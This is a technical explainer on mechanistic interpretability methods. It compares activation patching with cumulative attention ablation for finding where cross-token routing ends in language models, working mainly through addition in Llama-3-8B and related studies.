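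This was a serious weakness for their purposes, because they wanted to know which parts of the model bring the information in. It matters less for a routing boundary, because attention that can still overturn the answer in block 25 is cross-token routing, and a boundary at block 19 would ignore it. But attention that can overturn an answer may not be needed to produce it. If block 25 only delivered the same information a second time, a patch after block 19 would fail, because the second delivery would come from the target prompt. An unpatched model could still answer correctly without that attention, so patching would put the boundary too late.

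### Patching the output of attention instead

Minder and colleagues' main method is one of several that patch what a sublayer adds to the residual stream rather than the accumulated total. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) describe an early example for arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Working mainly with GPT-J on questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?", they replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at one position with its output for different operands. At the last position, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 (by their numbering) and from MLPs around layer 20.

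Stolfo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs that have different operands but the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Swapping a sublayer's output should still disturb the model if the sublayer carries the operands, but should do very little if it carries the result. The MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect, while the attention layers kept theirs. So in GPT-J, attention seems to bring the operands to the last position, where MLPs compute the sum. Patching with strict transfer can't make this distinction because it requires pairs with different answers. The effect sizes should be treated with some caution because the measure divides by probabilities that can be tiny, a problem Zhang and Nanda identified. Stolfo and colleagues report that log probabilities led to the same conclusions.

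In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of patching on the same prompts with Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks. Each prompt named a goal and asked whether it was short-term or long-term. One prompt in a pair might name the goal "to cook a warm dinner for the family", and the other "to become a top chef in the city". All prompts had 34 tokens, and the model had classified both goals correctly in each of the 160 pairs.

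Patching the last position's residual state had no detectable effect on the logit difference before block 20. After block 20, it recovered less than 10% of the difference between the two answers. Recovery then rose fairly smoothly, reaching 84% after block 27 when the source's answer was "short" and 80% when it was "long". The remaining nine blocks added the rest.

When only the attention output was patched, the effect varied much more sharply from block to block. Blocks 22, 25, 27 and 31 had the largest effects, and patching 25, 27 or 31 alone recovered roughly a third of the difference. The largest effect from patching MLP outputs was less than half the largest from attention.

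| Depth | Residual state at the last position | Attention output at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 20 | No detectable effect | Little effect |
| Blocks 20 to 27 | Rises from under 10% to 80–84% | Peaks at blocks 22, 25 and 27 |
| Blocks 28 to 36 | Slow rise to 100% | Peak at block 31, smaller ones at 34 and 35 |

The paper's layer numbers make the two results look less consistent than they are. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the residual state as it enters a layer but the attention output as it leaves one, so the same number refers to different points in the network. The table and text here correct for this. If they measured each step of the residual curve from the previous state, the five largest steps come from blocks 21, 22, 24, 25 and 27, three of which are also attention peaks.

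Patching in the attention output of block 31 alone recovers about a third of the difference, even though the residual curve leaves at most 16% to 20% for everything after block 27. This is probably because a saved attention output already reflects information that had reached the last position by that point in the source run. A head in block 31 can attend to the last position itself and pass on information that arrived ten blocks earlier, so its output could carry a lot of information about the answer without bringing in anything from another token. Contributions measured this way overlap, so they don't have to add up to 100%.

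A peak in attention patching is therefore a good clue to which blocks write the answer, but it doesn't reliably show when routing ends. In Qwen3-4B, the last large peak would suggest that routing continues up to block 31, whereas the residual curve suggests that most of the information the decision depends on had arrived by block 27. Even the residual curve gives no sharp boundary on this task. A threshold of 50% puts the boundary at block 24, while 90% puts it at block 31 or 32.

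Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the two directions of a patch behave differently, which averaging over them would have hidden. The source's answer gained probability at nearly the same rate in both directions, but the target's answer lost it sooner when the patch pushed the model towards "short" than when it pushed towards "long". On their normalised scale, the target's answer had lost half of its log probability by block 25 for "short" and block 27 for "long", and 90% by blocks 32 and 35 respectively.

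Their map of single positions differs from Nanda's. In the early layers, the decisive states were at the words of the goal. In the middle layers, states at the words "short-term or long-term" in the question also mattered, and the last position became decisive only in later layers. Information about the goal seems to move to the words in the question before it reaches the last position. Patching all the non-last positions together would not show this step, because the goal and the question are both in that group.

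### What both prompts have in common

Patching can't detect information that the two prompts share. The prompts for "512+130" and "347+76" both begin with "Calculate:", contain a plus sign and end with an equals sign. If the last position needs the information that the task is addition, the target prompt supplies it just as well as the source would. Nanda points out that his patches on the sentences about John and Mary don't show how the model identifies the kind of sentence or determines that a name should come next.

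This can make the boundary look too early. For example, both operands might reach the last position by block 17, while the plus sign's information arrives only in block 22. A last-token patch after block 17 or any later block would still transfer 642 every time, because attention in block 22 would copy the same information from the target prompt's own plus sign. The boundary would appear to be at block 17, although the model still depends on attention five blocks later.

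One remedy is to vary the operator as well. If the source is "512-130 = " and the target "347+76 = ", a last-token patch can produce 382 (everything from the source), 423 (everything from the target), 642 (the source's numbers, added) or 271 (the target's numbers, subtracted). An output of 642 would mean that the numbers had reached the last token before the operator did. However, this test requires a model that can subtract, and Llama-3.1-8B fails on about half of two-number subtractions.

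Stolfo and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-J by keeping the operands and changing the operator, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product. The effects were large in the early MLPs at the operator's tokens, and then in the same attention and MLP layers at the last position as for the operands. Information about the operator and the operands therefore seems to reach the last position at about the same depth in GPT-J. Pairs that all use addition can't show whether the same is true of Llama-3-8B.

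Pairs can also differ in unintended ways. In the prompts about goals, long-term goals tended to come with prestigious words such as "top" and "master", and short-term goals with everyday ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their patching results may partly reflect this vocabulary. They point out that the same attention layer, in block 25, was also the most important one when the model chose between sums of money at different dates, where no such words appear. Addition prompts mostly avoid this problem, though a pair like 7+300 and 512+130 differs in the length of the first number as well as its value.

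The instruction and the answer format are harder to vary than the operator, since changing them usually changes the number of tokens. This may not matter much when patching only the last token, because only the ends of the two prompts have to line up, and the formula Dumas and colleagues use allows prompts of different lengths. Nanda suggests comparing with something completely different, such as random tokens or ordinary text, but warns that this brings complications. For addition, a researcher could copy the last position's state from 512+130 into an unrelated text that also ends in a space. If the model still output 642, the copied state must have contained the operands, the operation and the fact that a number should follow. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because attention would keep adding information from the unrelated text in every remaining block.

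## Switching attention off from a given layer onward

A last-token patch can't reveal information that the source and target prompts share, such as the plus sign. Cumulative attention ablation avoids this problem because it uses a single prompt and disables attention in every block from a start block $s$ to the last. If the last position receives information about the plus sign only in block 22, disabling attention from block 18 onward should make the model fail.

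### The procedure

For a model with $N$ blocks, Yan's version works as follows.

1. Collect prompts that the unmodified model answers correctly.
2. Choose a start block $s$ and run blocks 1 to $s-1$ as usual.
3. In blocks $s$ to $N$, set the output of the attention sublayer to zero at every position. Keep the MLPs, the normalisation steps and the residual additions.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at the last position and count a success if it is the correct sum.
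5. Repeat for every $s$ from 1 to $N+1$, where $N+1$ means no ablation, and plot the accuracy $A(s)$ against $s$.

Attention ablation uses no source prompt, so the prompts can have different lengths. With 1,000 prompts and 32 blocks, the sweep takes 33,000 short runs, half as many as the patching sweep.

Both ends of the curve are predictable. With no ablation, accuracy is 100%, because the test uses only prompts the model already answers correctly. At $s = 1$ all attention is off, so the model gives the same output for every prompt. The most common answer in Yan's range is 999, which is correct for about 0.2% of the possible prompts, so accuracy can't be much higher than that.

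As the start block moves later, accuracy can fall as well as rise. Attention in a late block sometimes pushes a model towards a wrong answer, and switching it off then raises accuracy. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this for sentences containing "not". It is therefore safer to look for the earliest start block, $s^*$, at which accuracy is near 100% and stays there for every later start. The test then puts the boundary at block $s^* - 1$. In Yan's results table, accuracy is at least 99.9% with blocks 18 to 32 ablated and about 0% with blocks 17 to 32 ablated, which puts the boundary at block 17.

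The end of the ablated range matters as much as the start. Yan's layer numbering is inconsistent, so it's unclear whether the ablation covered the final block. If it didn't, the last position could still attend to the other tokens in that block.

### What a correct answer proves

With the attention output at zero, block $l$ only adds the output of its MLP. Write $T^l(v) = v + \text{MLP}^l(v)$ for that step. The final state of the last position is then

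$$h_n^N = T^N(T^{N-1}(\cdots T^s(h_n^{s-1})\cdots))$$

The model's answer is the highest-scoring token after the final normalisation and unembedding, so it is some function $G_s(h_n^{s-1})$. The function $G_s$ depends on the model's weights, but the prompt affects the answer only through $h_n^{s-1}$.

Suppose $G_s$ returns 423 for 347+76 and 642 for 512+130. The two states after block $s-1$ must then differ, and the MLPs in the remaining blocks must turn that difference into the two answers without attention. This is a stronger result than finding the operands in the state with a trained classifier. A classifier might recover operands stored in a form that only a later attention head can use, but the ablated model would then fail.

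Yan zeroes attention at all nine positions, but zeroing it at the last position alone would give the same answer. A one-token answer comes from the last position only, and the formula for $h_n^N$ contains no state from any other position, so nothing that happens at "347" or "76" from block $s$ onward can affect the answer.

This equivalence holds only because attention at the last position stays off through the final block. If the researcher disables attention only in blocks 10 to 14, block 15 can again read from the other positions, and their states depend on whether the ablation included them. If the answer has more than one token, each new token is predicted from a new position, and the researcher must disable attention there too. The choice for the other positions then still makes no difference, because the new position reads from them only before block $s$, where the ablation hasn't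 changed their states.

The formula also lets the researcher run the sweep with much less computation. One ordinary run provides the last position's state at every depth, and each of these vectors can then be passed through the remaining MLPs on its own. For one nine-token prompt, that takes 528 MLP evaluations. Running the full model for each of the 32 start blocks would take 9,216 updates, one for each position in each block of each run. Comparing the results of both methods on a few prompts is a good check of the code.

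If the model still answers correctly with attention zeroed from block $s$ onward, no routing is needed after block $s-1$. A wrong answer could have several causes, because zeroing the output removes more than routing. It also stops the last position from attending to itself, which is computation, and removes anything that attention adds in the same way to every prompt, which the MLPs may have come to depend on during training.

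A correct answer after the ablation also doesn't show that late attention is normally inactive. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual heads on three-number sums and found two, in blocks 27 and 29, whose output consistently pointed to the correct sum. Both heads put most of their attention weight on the first token, which can't contain the sum, so they presumably read it from the last position. If the same heads are active in two-number sums, Yan's ablation removes both and the model still answers correctly.

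Zhou and colleagues chose a cumulative ablation partly because it resembles the logit lens. Applying the lens after block $k$ amounts to zeroing every later sublayer, both attention and MLP. Cumulative attention ablation keeps the later MLPs, so the difference between the two shows what those MLPs contribute. In Llama-3-8B, MLPs appear to be largely responsible for turning the state after block 17 into the answer that the logit lens shows around block 25.

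### Zeros, averages and masks

The simplest way to disable attention is to set its output to zero. The main alternative is to replace the output with an average, which removes the part that varies between prompts and keeps the part they have in common. That common part can matter. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into small components, and in one attention layer a single output component acts like a fixed bias. Removing the layer's other output components lowered the probability of the predicted token only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the bias essentially destroyed performance. The paper attributes this to later parts of the model relying on the bias to keep activations at their typical size. In the layer before, however, removing the other components reduced the probability to less than 0.001.

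An average used to replace attention's output must not contain information about the prompt being tested. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that state a few facts, define a logical expression and ask for its truth value. It replaced the activations of one part of the prompt, such as the facts, with an average over the tokens of the same prompt. This worked for comparing the parts, but it wouldn't work for a cumulative ablation of addition. The average over the nine positions of "Calculate: 347+76 = " includes attention's output at "76" and at the equals sign, so it could carry information about the operands to the last position. An average over many other sums, taken separately for each position and block, avoids this. Attention in each ablated block then adds a fixed vector, so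 the answer still depends only on $h_n^{s-1}$.

Attention knockout is more selective. It sets a head's attention scores for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weights for those pairs become zero and the others grow to keep the total at one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete factual sentences. They concluded that the MLPs in the lower layers build a representation of the subject that contains many of its attributes, and that the attribute needed to complete the sentence is extracted mostly by attention.

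Later work suggests that the first step varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. Its method is also called knockout, but it blocks a whole sublayer's output, so it is closer to zeroing than to masking single connections.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knocking out attention between two positions at one layer doesn't account for information that passed between them earlier. This doesn't undermine their finding, because they were looking for connections the model needs despite such leaks, but it does matter for locating a boundary. Suppose a researcher stops the last position from reading "347" in blocks 10 to 32 and the model still gets the sum right. The last position may have read 347 before block 10, or the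 equals sign may have picked it up and passed it on later. Only masking every connection from the earlier tokens to the last position rules out the second route.

Zhou and colleagues allow each token to attend only to itself and to the first token in the sequence. They spare the first token because many heads attend to it by default when they have no specific function to perform, a pattern known as an attention sink. Mamidanna and colleagues use the same restriction.

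Keeping the first token doesn't weaken the proof as long as that token is the marker that opens every sequence. The marker has no earlier tokens to read from, so its state at each layer is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the operands. If a tokeniser adds no marker, the first token of "347+76 = " is the first operand, and the last position can still read it, which the restriction is meant to prevent.

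| Method | What it removes | What it keeps | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the output to zero | Everything attention adds | Residual stream and MLPs | The state after block $s-1$ was enough |
| Replacing the output with an average over other prompts | The part that varies between prompts | The average contribution of attention | The state after block $s-1$ was enough |
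| Masking chosen connections before the softmax | Direct reading from the chosen tokens | All other connections, with larger weights | The model didn't need to read those tokens directly from block $s$ on |
| Allowing only the first and current token | Reading from every token in between | Reading from the first token and from itself, with larger weights | The state after block $s-1$ was enough, if the first token never varies |

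The last method comes closest to the definition of a routing boundary, because it removes attention between tokens and lets the last position keep processing its own state. Zeroing the output is a harsher test, so a success is more convincing but a failure is more ambiguous. It makes sense to repeat a failed run with one of the milder methods. If the model also fails when it can attend to the first and current tokens, it is more likely that the failure comes from missing information from the other tokens.

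In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) left attention on but replaced the states of earlier tokens at one layer with random vectors, in four models on four tasks. In the final 30–50% of layers this often had little or no effect, while in earlier layers it could reduce performance to chance. Random vectors contain no information about the prompt, so a correct answer again shows that the last position already had enough information. A wrong answer is hard to interpret here too, because attention may have added noise to a last-position state that already had enough information.

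### How much attention goes to the first token

To check that their restriction wouldn't disrupt the models too much, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the last token's attention goes to the first token and to itself. Averaged over all layers, heads and prompts, the share was 79.5% in Llama-3.1, 78.0% in Mistral-v0.1, 70.3% in Qwen3, 68.0% in Qwen2.5, 67.9% in Gemma-2 and 63.9% in OLMo-2. All six were base models with around 7 billion parameters.

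These figures suggest that the restriction changes most heads only moderately. In a head with the Llama-3.1 average, the two remaining weights would grow by about a quarter. But the average is very weak evidence of where routing takes place. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a single head that puts all its weight on an operand lowers the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. Addition in the closely related Llama-3-8B seems to depend on only a few heads, so routing the operands might not visibly change the average.

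### Two results that seem to conflict

Mamidanna and colleagues always let tokens attend to the first token, because they found that removing this connection was "devastating to model performance". They give no figures and don't specify the layers. Yan zeroed all attention from block 18 onward, including attention to the first token, with almost no loss. Both results are for Llama-3-8B on arithmetic, and neither paper explains the difference.

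The most plausible explanation is that masking and zeroing affect the remaining attention weights differently. The first row below contains invented weights for a head that attends mostly to the first token.

| Intervention | First token | Current token | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Zero the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow the first and current token | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
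| Allow the current token only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mask only the first token | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If only the current token is left, its weight must be 1, which is 20 times its usual value. Every head in every restricted block would then add a greatly enlarged copy of something it normally adds in small amounts. Masking only the first token makes all the other weights four times as large. Zeroing adds nothing, which may well be less harmful. If so, the damage comes from the weight that moves to other tokens, and the content of the first token may hardly matter.

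Another possible explanation is the choice of blocks. Yan's successful ablation starts at block 18, whereas the restrictions in Mamidanna and colleagues' experiments also cover earlier blocks, where losing the first token might be much more harmful. Mamidanna and colleagues found that only a handful of the 64 heads in blocks 16 and 17 are important for the sums, and that some of these attend mostly to the first token. In those blocks, the first token could supply a constant that later MLPs need, much like the bias in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. By block 18 that constant would already be in the residual stream, so zeroing attention from there on wouldn't remove it.

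The prompts differ too. Mamidanna and colleagues developed their method on sums of three numbers up to 100, while Yan used sums of two numbers up to 999. This seems less likely to explain why one result was a collapse and the other almost no loss.

A small experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. On one set of prompts, a researcher would restrict attention from block 18 onward in three ways: setting the attention output to zero, allowing attention only to the first and current tokens, and allowing attention only to the current token. If only the third fails, the shifted weight is probably the cause. To confirm this, they could set the first token's weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. If all three succeed from block 18 but fail from an earlier block where the first token is still essential, the choice of blocks is the better explanation.

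### Sweeping from the end and from the start

The procedure above works backwards from the last block to test whether attention in the early blocks is enough to produce the answer. A sweep from the start disables attention in block 1, then in blocks 1 and 2, and so on, to test whether attention in the late blocks is enough. Darade and Thorat (2026) ran both sweeps on the same models in *Represented Is Not Computed*.

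The models were small transformers with 10 blocks, trained to find a single digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives the number, the base and the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right. In base 16, for instance, 255 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is "15" for positions 0 and 1 and "00" for position 2. Three models trained with different random seeds answered an average of 99.83% of unseen prompts correctly.

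Darade and Thorat masked attention only from the positions that produce the two-digit answer to the token that names the digit's position, so the model could still read the number and the base. They number the layers from 0 to 9, so their layers 4 to 9 are blocks 5 to 10 here.

| Sweep | Blocks masked | Blocks that can still read the digit position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end | 5–10 | 1–4 | 99.75% |
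| From the end | 3–10 | 1–2 | 91.04% |
| From the end | 2–10 | 1 | 35.06% |
| Both | 1–10 | None | 32.06% |
| From the start | 1 | 2–10 | 99.83% |
| From the start | 1–2 | 3–10 | 73.08% |
| From the start | 1–3 | 4–10 | 55.85% |

In the sweep from the end, the largest drop among these rows is 56 percentage points, which occurs when block 2 is added to the masked blocks. However, later blocks can supply much of the same information if the early ones don't. In the sweep from the start, accuracy is still 73.08% with blocks 1 and 2 both masked, compared with 32.06% when no block can read the digit position. The sweep from the end understates the later blocks' role because it masks them while blocks 1 to 4 are intact, when their contribution isn't needed.

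The boundary depends on the chosen accuracy threshold. When accuracy is averaged over the three models, the boundary is block 2 at a 90% threshold and block 3 or 4 at 99%. With blocks 3 to 10 masked, two of the models reached 95.79% and 94.82%, but the third reached only 82.50%, below the 90% threshold that the average meets.

The floor of 32% is much higher than the 0.2% for addition because the model still has the number and the base. Each number and base allow only a few digit positions, and the answer for one of them is nearly always "00", so a guess has a fair chance of being right. A narrow mask like this needs its own floor, which the researcher can measure by masking the connection in every block.

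A similar mask could test when information about each operand reaches the answer position in an addition prompt, but the result would be harder to interpret because other tokens could relay that information. In "347+76 = ", for example, any token after "347" could pass it on. Darade and Thorat's prompts avoid this problem because the token that names the digit's position comes directly before the first answer position, with no other prompt token in between.

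In a pretrained language model, switching attention off from the first layer up to a given layer is riskier than switching it off from a given layer onward, which leaves the early blocks intact. When Mamidanna and colleagues let each token in the early blocks attend only to itself and the first token, the model got no sums right, even though a milder intervention showed that information about the operands doesn't need to move between tokens that early. Early attention apparently does general work that every later block relies on.

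Cumulative attention ablation also works when more than one block moves the same information to the last position, which can make patching place the boundary too late. If blocks 17 and 25 both move the operands there, the model still answers correctly with attention off from block 18 onward. Ablation therefore places the boundary at block 17, which fits the definition of a routing boundary as the last block whose cross-token attention is needed for the answer.

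### Windows and single layers

A windowed ablation disables attention in a few neighbouring layers and leaves it on elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues moved such a window through Llama-3.1-8B, restricting attention only at the last token. Windows around the layer they number 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, windows around layer 17 raised it, and much later windows had little effect. A cumulative ablation that starts before layer 14 disables attention in both the helpful layers around 14 and the harmful ones around 17, so it measures only their combined effect.

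When attention is switched off only within a window of layers, the blocks after the window still have working attention and can respond to the change. Zhou and colleagues partly prevented this by fixing the attention weights in all other layers to their values from the normal run. A sweep from the end doesn't need this step because no attention remains after the start block, so only the MLPs can respond.

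When only one layer is disabled, the model can often do without it, even if the layer is important, because other layers carry the same information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how often a model took a shortcut based on a name in its input, then blocked attention from certain marker tokens to the name. Blocking it in a single layer changed the rate by at most 41.2 percentage points, less than blocking it in a window of four layers. The paper concludes that each layer in the window carries part of the information.

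In Llama-3-8B, single layers have large effects on arithmetic. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to any other token except the first, in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 16 caused a large drop in performance on every task, and doing it in layer 17 affected all but two. The heads for the individual operands are in these same two layers.

Surprisingly, block 14 also mattered for $A-B+C$ and $A-B-C$. In their reduced model, they replace the states after block 15 with averages over prompts that share the same token and operators. This discards whatever block 14 brought to the last position about the specific numbers, yet on $A-B-C$ the reduced model still reproduces 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. They leave the discrepancy to future work. One possible explanation is that block 14 delivers something that all prompts of that form share, such as the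 minus sign. The averages would preserve that information, while switching off attention in block 14 would remove it.

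## Combining the two tests: addition in Llama-3-8B

Shared information and repeated reading can mislead a patching test, while an ablation test can fail simply because the intervention damages the model. Because the two tests go wrong in different ways, running both at the same depth rules out many wrong explanations.

### Four possible outcomes

For a given depth $k$, one set of runs patches the last position's state after block $k$, and another disables attention in every block from $k+1$ onward.

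| | Ablated model still answers correctly | Ablated model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch transfers the source's answer** | The last position has all it needs, and later attention doesn't change the answer. | Later attention supplies something both prompts share, or the ablation itself does damage. |
| **Patch fails** | The last position has all it needs, but later attention reads the target's operands again and overrides the copied state. | Information about the operands probably still has to arrive. |

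A model that reads the plus sign only in block 22 would fall in the upper right cell after block 17, and one that reads the operands in block 17 and again in block 25 could fall in the lower left. Shared information is the first explanation to consider when patching gives the earlier boundary, and repeated reading is the first to consider when ablation gives the earlier one.

Patching and ablating in the same run might look like a useful third test, but it adds nothing. With attention off from block $k+1$, the answer is a function $G_{k+1}$ of the last position's state alone, so the combined run on target $T$ with a state from source $S$ gives

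$$G_{k+1}(h_n^k(S))$$

An ablated run on the source prompt gives exactly the same output. This does explain the lower left cell, though. If the copied state produces 642 with later attention off and a different output with it on, later attention must cause the difference.

The routing boundary depends on which attention is necessary for the answer, so when the tests disagree, a successful ablation outweighs a failed patch. The patch is still useful because it leaves every later block intact, so it shows what controls the answer in a model that otherwise works normally.

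### What Yan found

Yan ran both tests on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The ablation used a separate set of prompts, again limited to ones the unmodified model answers correctly. The layer numbers below come from the paper's tables.

| Intervention | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token patch | 0–16 | 0.00 strict transfer |
| Last-token patch | 17–32 | 1.00 strict transfer |
| Non-last patch | 0–16 | about 0.99 strict transfer |
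| Non-last patch | 17–32 | about 0.00 strict transfer |
| Attention set to zero | 17–32 | about 0% accuracy |
| Attention set to zero | 18–32 | at least 99.9% accuracy |

If these numbers count blocks from 1, each result narrows down the boundary a little further:

1. After block 16, replacing all the other positions' states is enough to change the answer to the source's. Attention must therefore still carry decisive information about the operands to the last position in block 17 or later.
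2. After block 17, replacing the last position's state alone is enough. Attention from block 18 onward brings in nothing that can restore the target's answer.
3. With attention off from block 18 onward, the model still gets the sum right. It doesn't need late attention for shared information such as the plus sign either.
4. With attention off from block 17 onward, it gets almost nothing right, so adding block 17 to the ablated range makes the difference.

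Both tests succeed at depth 17 and fail at depth 16. The non-last patch at depth 16 makes it much less likely that the ablated model fails only because zeroing attention damages it, and shows that the operands still have to reach the last position.

The fourth step doesn't prove that an intact model needs block 17. If only that block's attention were switched off, a later block might bring in the operands instead. Checking this would take a separate test.

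### Which block is layer 16?

Yan gives both 16 and 17 as the boundary layer, and the two numbers can describe the same step. Layer 16 is the last layer at which the other positions control the answer, and layer 17 is the first at which the last position does. The attention that causes this change is in block 17.

The mismatch between the text and the table on ablation is harder to explain, because the two contradict each other at layer 17. According to the text, accuracy collapses when the ablation starts at or before layer 16 and is essentially unchanged when it starts at layer 17 or later. In the table, accuracy is about 0% when the ablation starts at layer 17.

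The mistake may come from writing "from layer 17 onward" for both experiments. The ablation that matches a patch at layer 17 starts at layer 18, as in the table.

Because the last layer in the appendix is 31, the tables might also count from 0, despite the definition in the main text. That leaves three main readings:

| Reading | Patch first succeeds after | Ablation is harmless from | Boundary |
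|---|---|---|---|
| Tables as printed, counting from 1 | Block 17 | Block 18 | Block 17 |
| Tables as printed, counting from 0 | Block 18 | Block 19 | Block 18 |
| Patching table and ablation text, counting from 1 | Block 17 | Block 17 | Block 17 by patching, block 16 by ablation |

The first reading is the most plausible. The patching table runs from 0 to 32, giving 33 depths, which matches the embeddings plus 32 blocks. If the blocks were numbered from 0, the last would be layer 31, and there would be no layer 32. The third reading is possible but requires an odd coincidence. The last position would already hold everything needed for the answer after block 16, yet block 17 would read the operands again and override the copied state in essentially every pair.

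The full ablation curve would help because it would show accuracy for every start layer. Yan refers readers to the appendix for it, but the appendix contains only the patching curve. The table covers just two start layers, so the evidence that accuracy stays high for all later starts is the sentence in the text that contains the error. The paper's later experiments, which edit single digits of the answer at the last position, all depend on the paper having located the boundary correctly.

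No corrected version seems to have been published. At the end of August 2026, Yan's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, did not include the February preprint. It listed only an earlier paper, *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), which applied trained classifiers and the logit lens to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Those methods show what is readable at each depth, so they can't settle the numbering. The code isn't available to check yet either, because Yan promises to release it only if the preprint is accepted.

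### A reduced model in three stages

An earlier study of the same model, which Mamidanna and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, provides an independent check. They looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets the model add, mainly using sums of three numbers up to 100, such as "12 + 34 + 56 = ". Their reduced model, which they call All-for-One, has three stages.

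**Waiting.** For the first $L_{\text{wait}}$ blocks, no token may receive information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. To enforce this, Mamidanna and colleagues replace the state at each position $t$ with an average:

$$\tilde h_t^{L_{\text{wait}}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, h_t^{L_{\text{wait}}}(X') \mid X'_t = X_t \,\right]$$

Here $X'$ is a random prompt of the same form, with the same token at position $t$ and the same operators. This is called context-aware mean ablation. At "34", for example, the average covers many sums with 34 as the second number and other numbers around it. The averaged state still represents 34 in the middle of a three-number sum, but it contains nothing about 12 or 56. The final token is the same in every prompt, so its average doesn't depend on the prompt and contains nothing about any of the three numbers.

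**Transfer.** In the next $L_{\text{transfer}}$ blocks, the last position may attend to every token, while every other token may attend only to itself and the first token. This technique, called attention-based peeking, masks all other connections before the softmax.

In the final stage, which covers all remaining blocks, the last position can also attend only to itself and the first token. This is a cumulative attention ablation, but restricting attention this way is milder than setting the attention output to zero.

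The first two stages also help locate where the model does the adding, which neither patching nor ablation can do. In the reduced model, the position of "34" never receives 12, so it can't compute 46 and pass that on. The last position therefore has to combine the three numbers. With 15 waiting blocks and 2 transfer blocks, the reduced model still reproduces 99.5% of the full model's correct answers.

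This shows that the last position can do all the adding, though the full model might also use other routes. To check, Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and head of the full and reduced models and found very similar patterns. They conclude that both models follow the same path. That is reasonable, but the logit lens would miss a partial sum stored in a form it can't decode.

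### How long the model can wait, and when it can stop reading

They found these lengths in steps. First they applied only the waiting stage, leaving all later blocks unchanged. Accuracy stayed high with up to 15 waiting blocks and collapsed at 16. They then blocked attention between the tokens before the last one, which did not reduce accuracy. Finally, they blocked the last position's attention to other tokens, starting from the end of the network and working backwards, and found that two transfer blocks were enough.

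They also tried all the other combinations of the two lengths. High accuracy required two conditions:

$$L_{\text{wait}} \le 15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{wait}} + L_{\text{transfer}} \ge 17$$

Both lengths are counts of blocks, so the conditions hold whether the numbering starts from 0 or 1. (The paper has a small slip of its own. It describes the final reduced model as having 14 waiting layers, although $L_{\text{wait}} = 15$ means there are 15.)

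The second condition corresponds to Yan's ablation. The model can still add when cross-token attention is removed from block 18 onward, but not when it is removed from block 17 onward. This version still lets the last position attend to itself and to the first token, so the collapse at block 17 is unlikely to be due only to the harshness of zeroing attention. It also alters the early blocks, so the two tests aren't identical, but both give the same block despite using different prompts and different ways of disabling attention.

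The agreement is also evidence against reading Yan's tables as numbered from 0, which would put the boundary at block 18. But if we use the agreement to choose between readings, we can't also count it as independent confirmation of the exact block. For that confirmation, we need the argument from the 33 depths.

The first condition shows, as a search from the end can't, that in three-number sums block 16 brings information about the particular numbers to the last position, and that later blocks don't make up for its loss. With 16 waiting blocks, the averages erase this information. The model then fails, even though the numbers are all still present at their own tokens and attention works normally in the remaining 16 blocks.

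The two conditions aren't sufficient. Starting the transfer stage in block 7 or earlier also reduces accuracy, because the tokens before the last one lose the context that the averages would have preserved.

The same reduced model keeps only 85.4% of the correct answers on two-number sums written as "A+B=", which are closer to Yan's, but it keeps close to 100% on some versions written in words. The lost answers may come from prompts that need routing after block 17, but the waiting stage could also be responsible.

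### A handful of heads

The single-layer removals hurt every task in block 16 and all but two in block 17, which supports the importance of both blocks. For the tasks that were hurt, they also fill the gap in Yan's ablation, because the later blocks were still intact and did not make up for the loss.

Mamidanna and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible. Starting from the reduced model, they tried removing each of the 64 heads in blocks 16 and 17, removed the one whose loss mattered least, and repeated this until none remained. These are the last steps for $A+B+C$:

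| Heads left | Head removed last | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The last of the 59 least important heads | 95.5% |
| 4 | One in block 16 | 93.0% |
| 3 | One in block 17 | 64.5% |
| 2 | The block 16 head that attends to the second number | 8.5% |
| 1 | The block 16 head that attends to the third number | 1.5% |
| 0 | The block 17 head that attends to the first number | 0.5% |

The three heads that attend to the numbers give 64.5% on their own. Adding a fourth head, in block 17, raises this to 93.0%. Mamidanna and colleagues don't link this head to a particular number, so it is presumably one of those that attend mostly to the first token. It may supply a constant rather than an operand.

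All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used 200 prompts. If so, the 64.5% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. Removing heads one at a time also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because a head that seems unimportant early on might have been useful in another combination.

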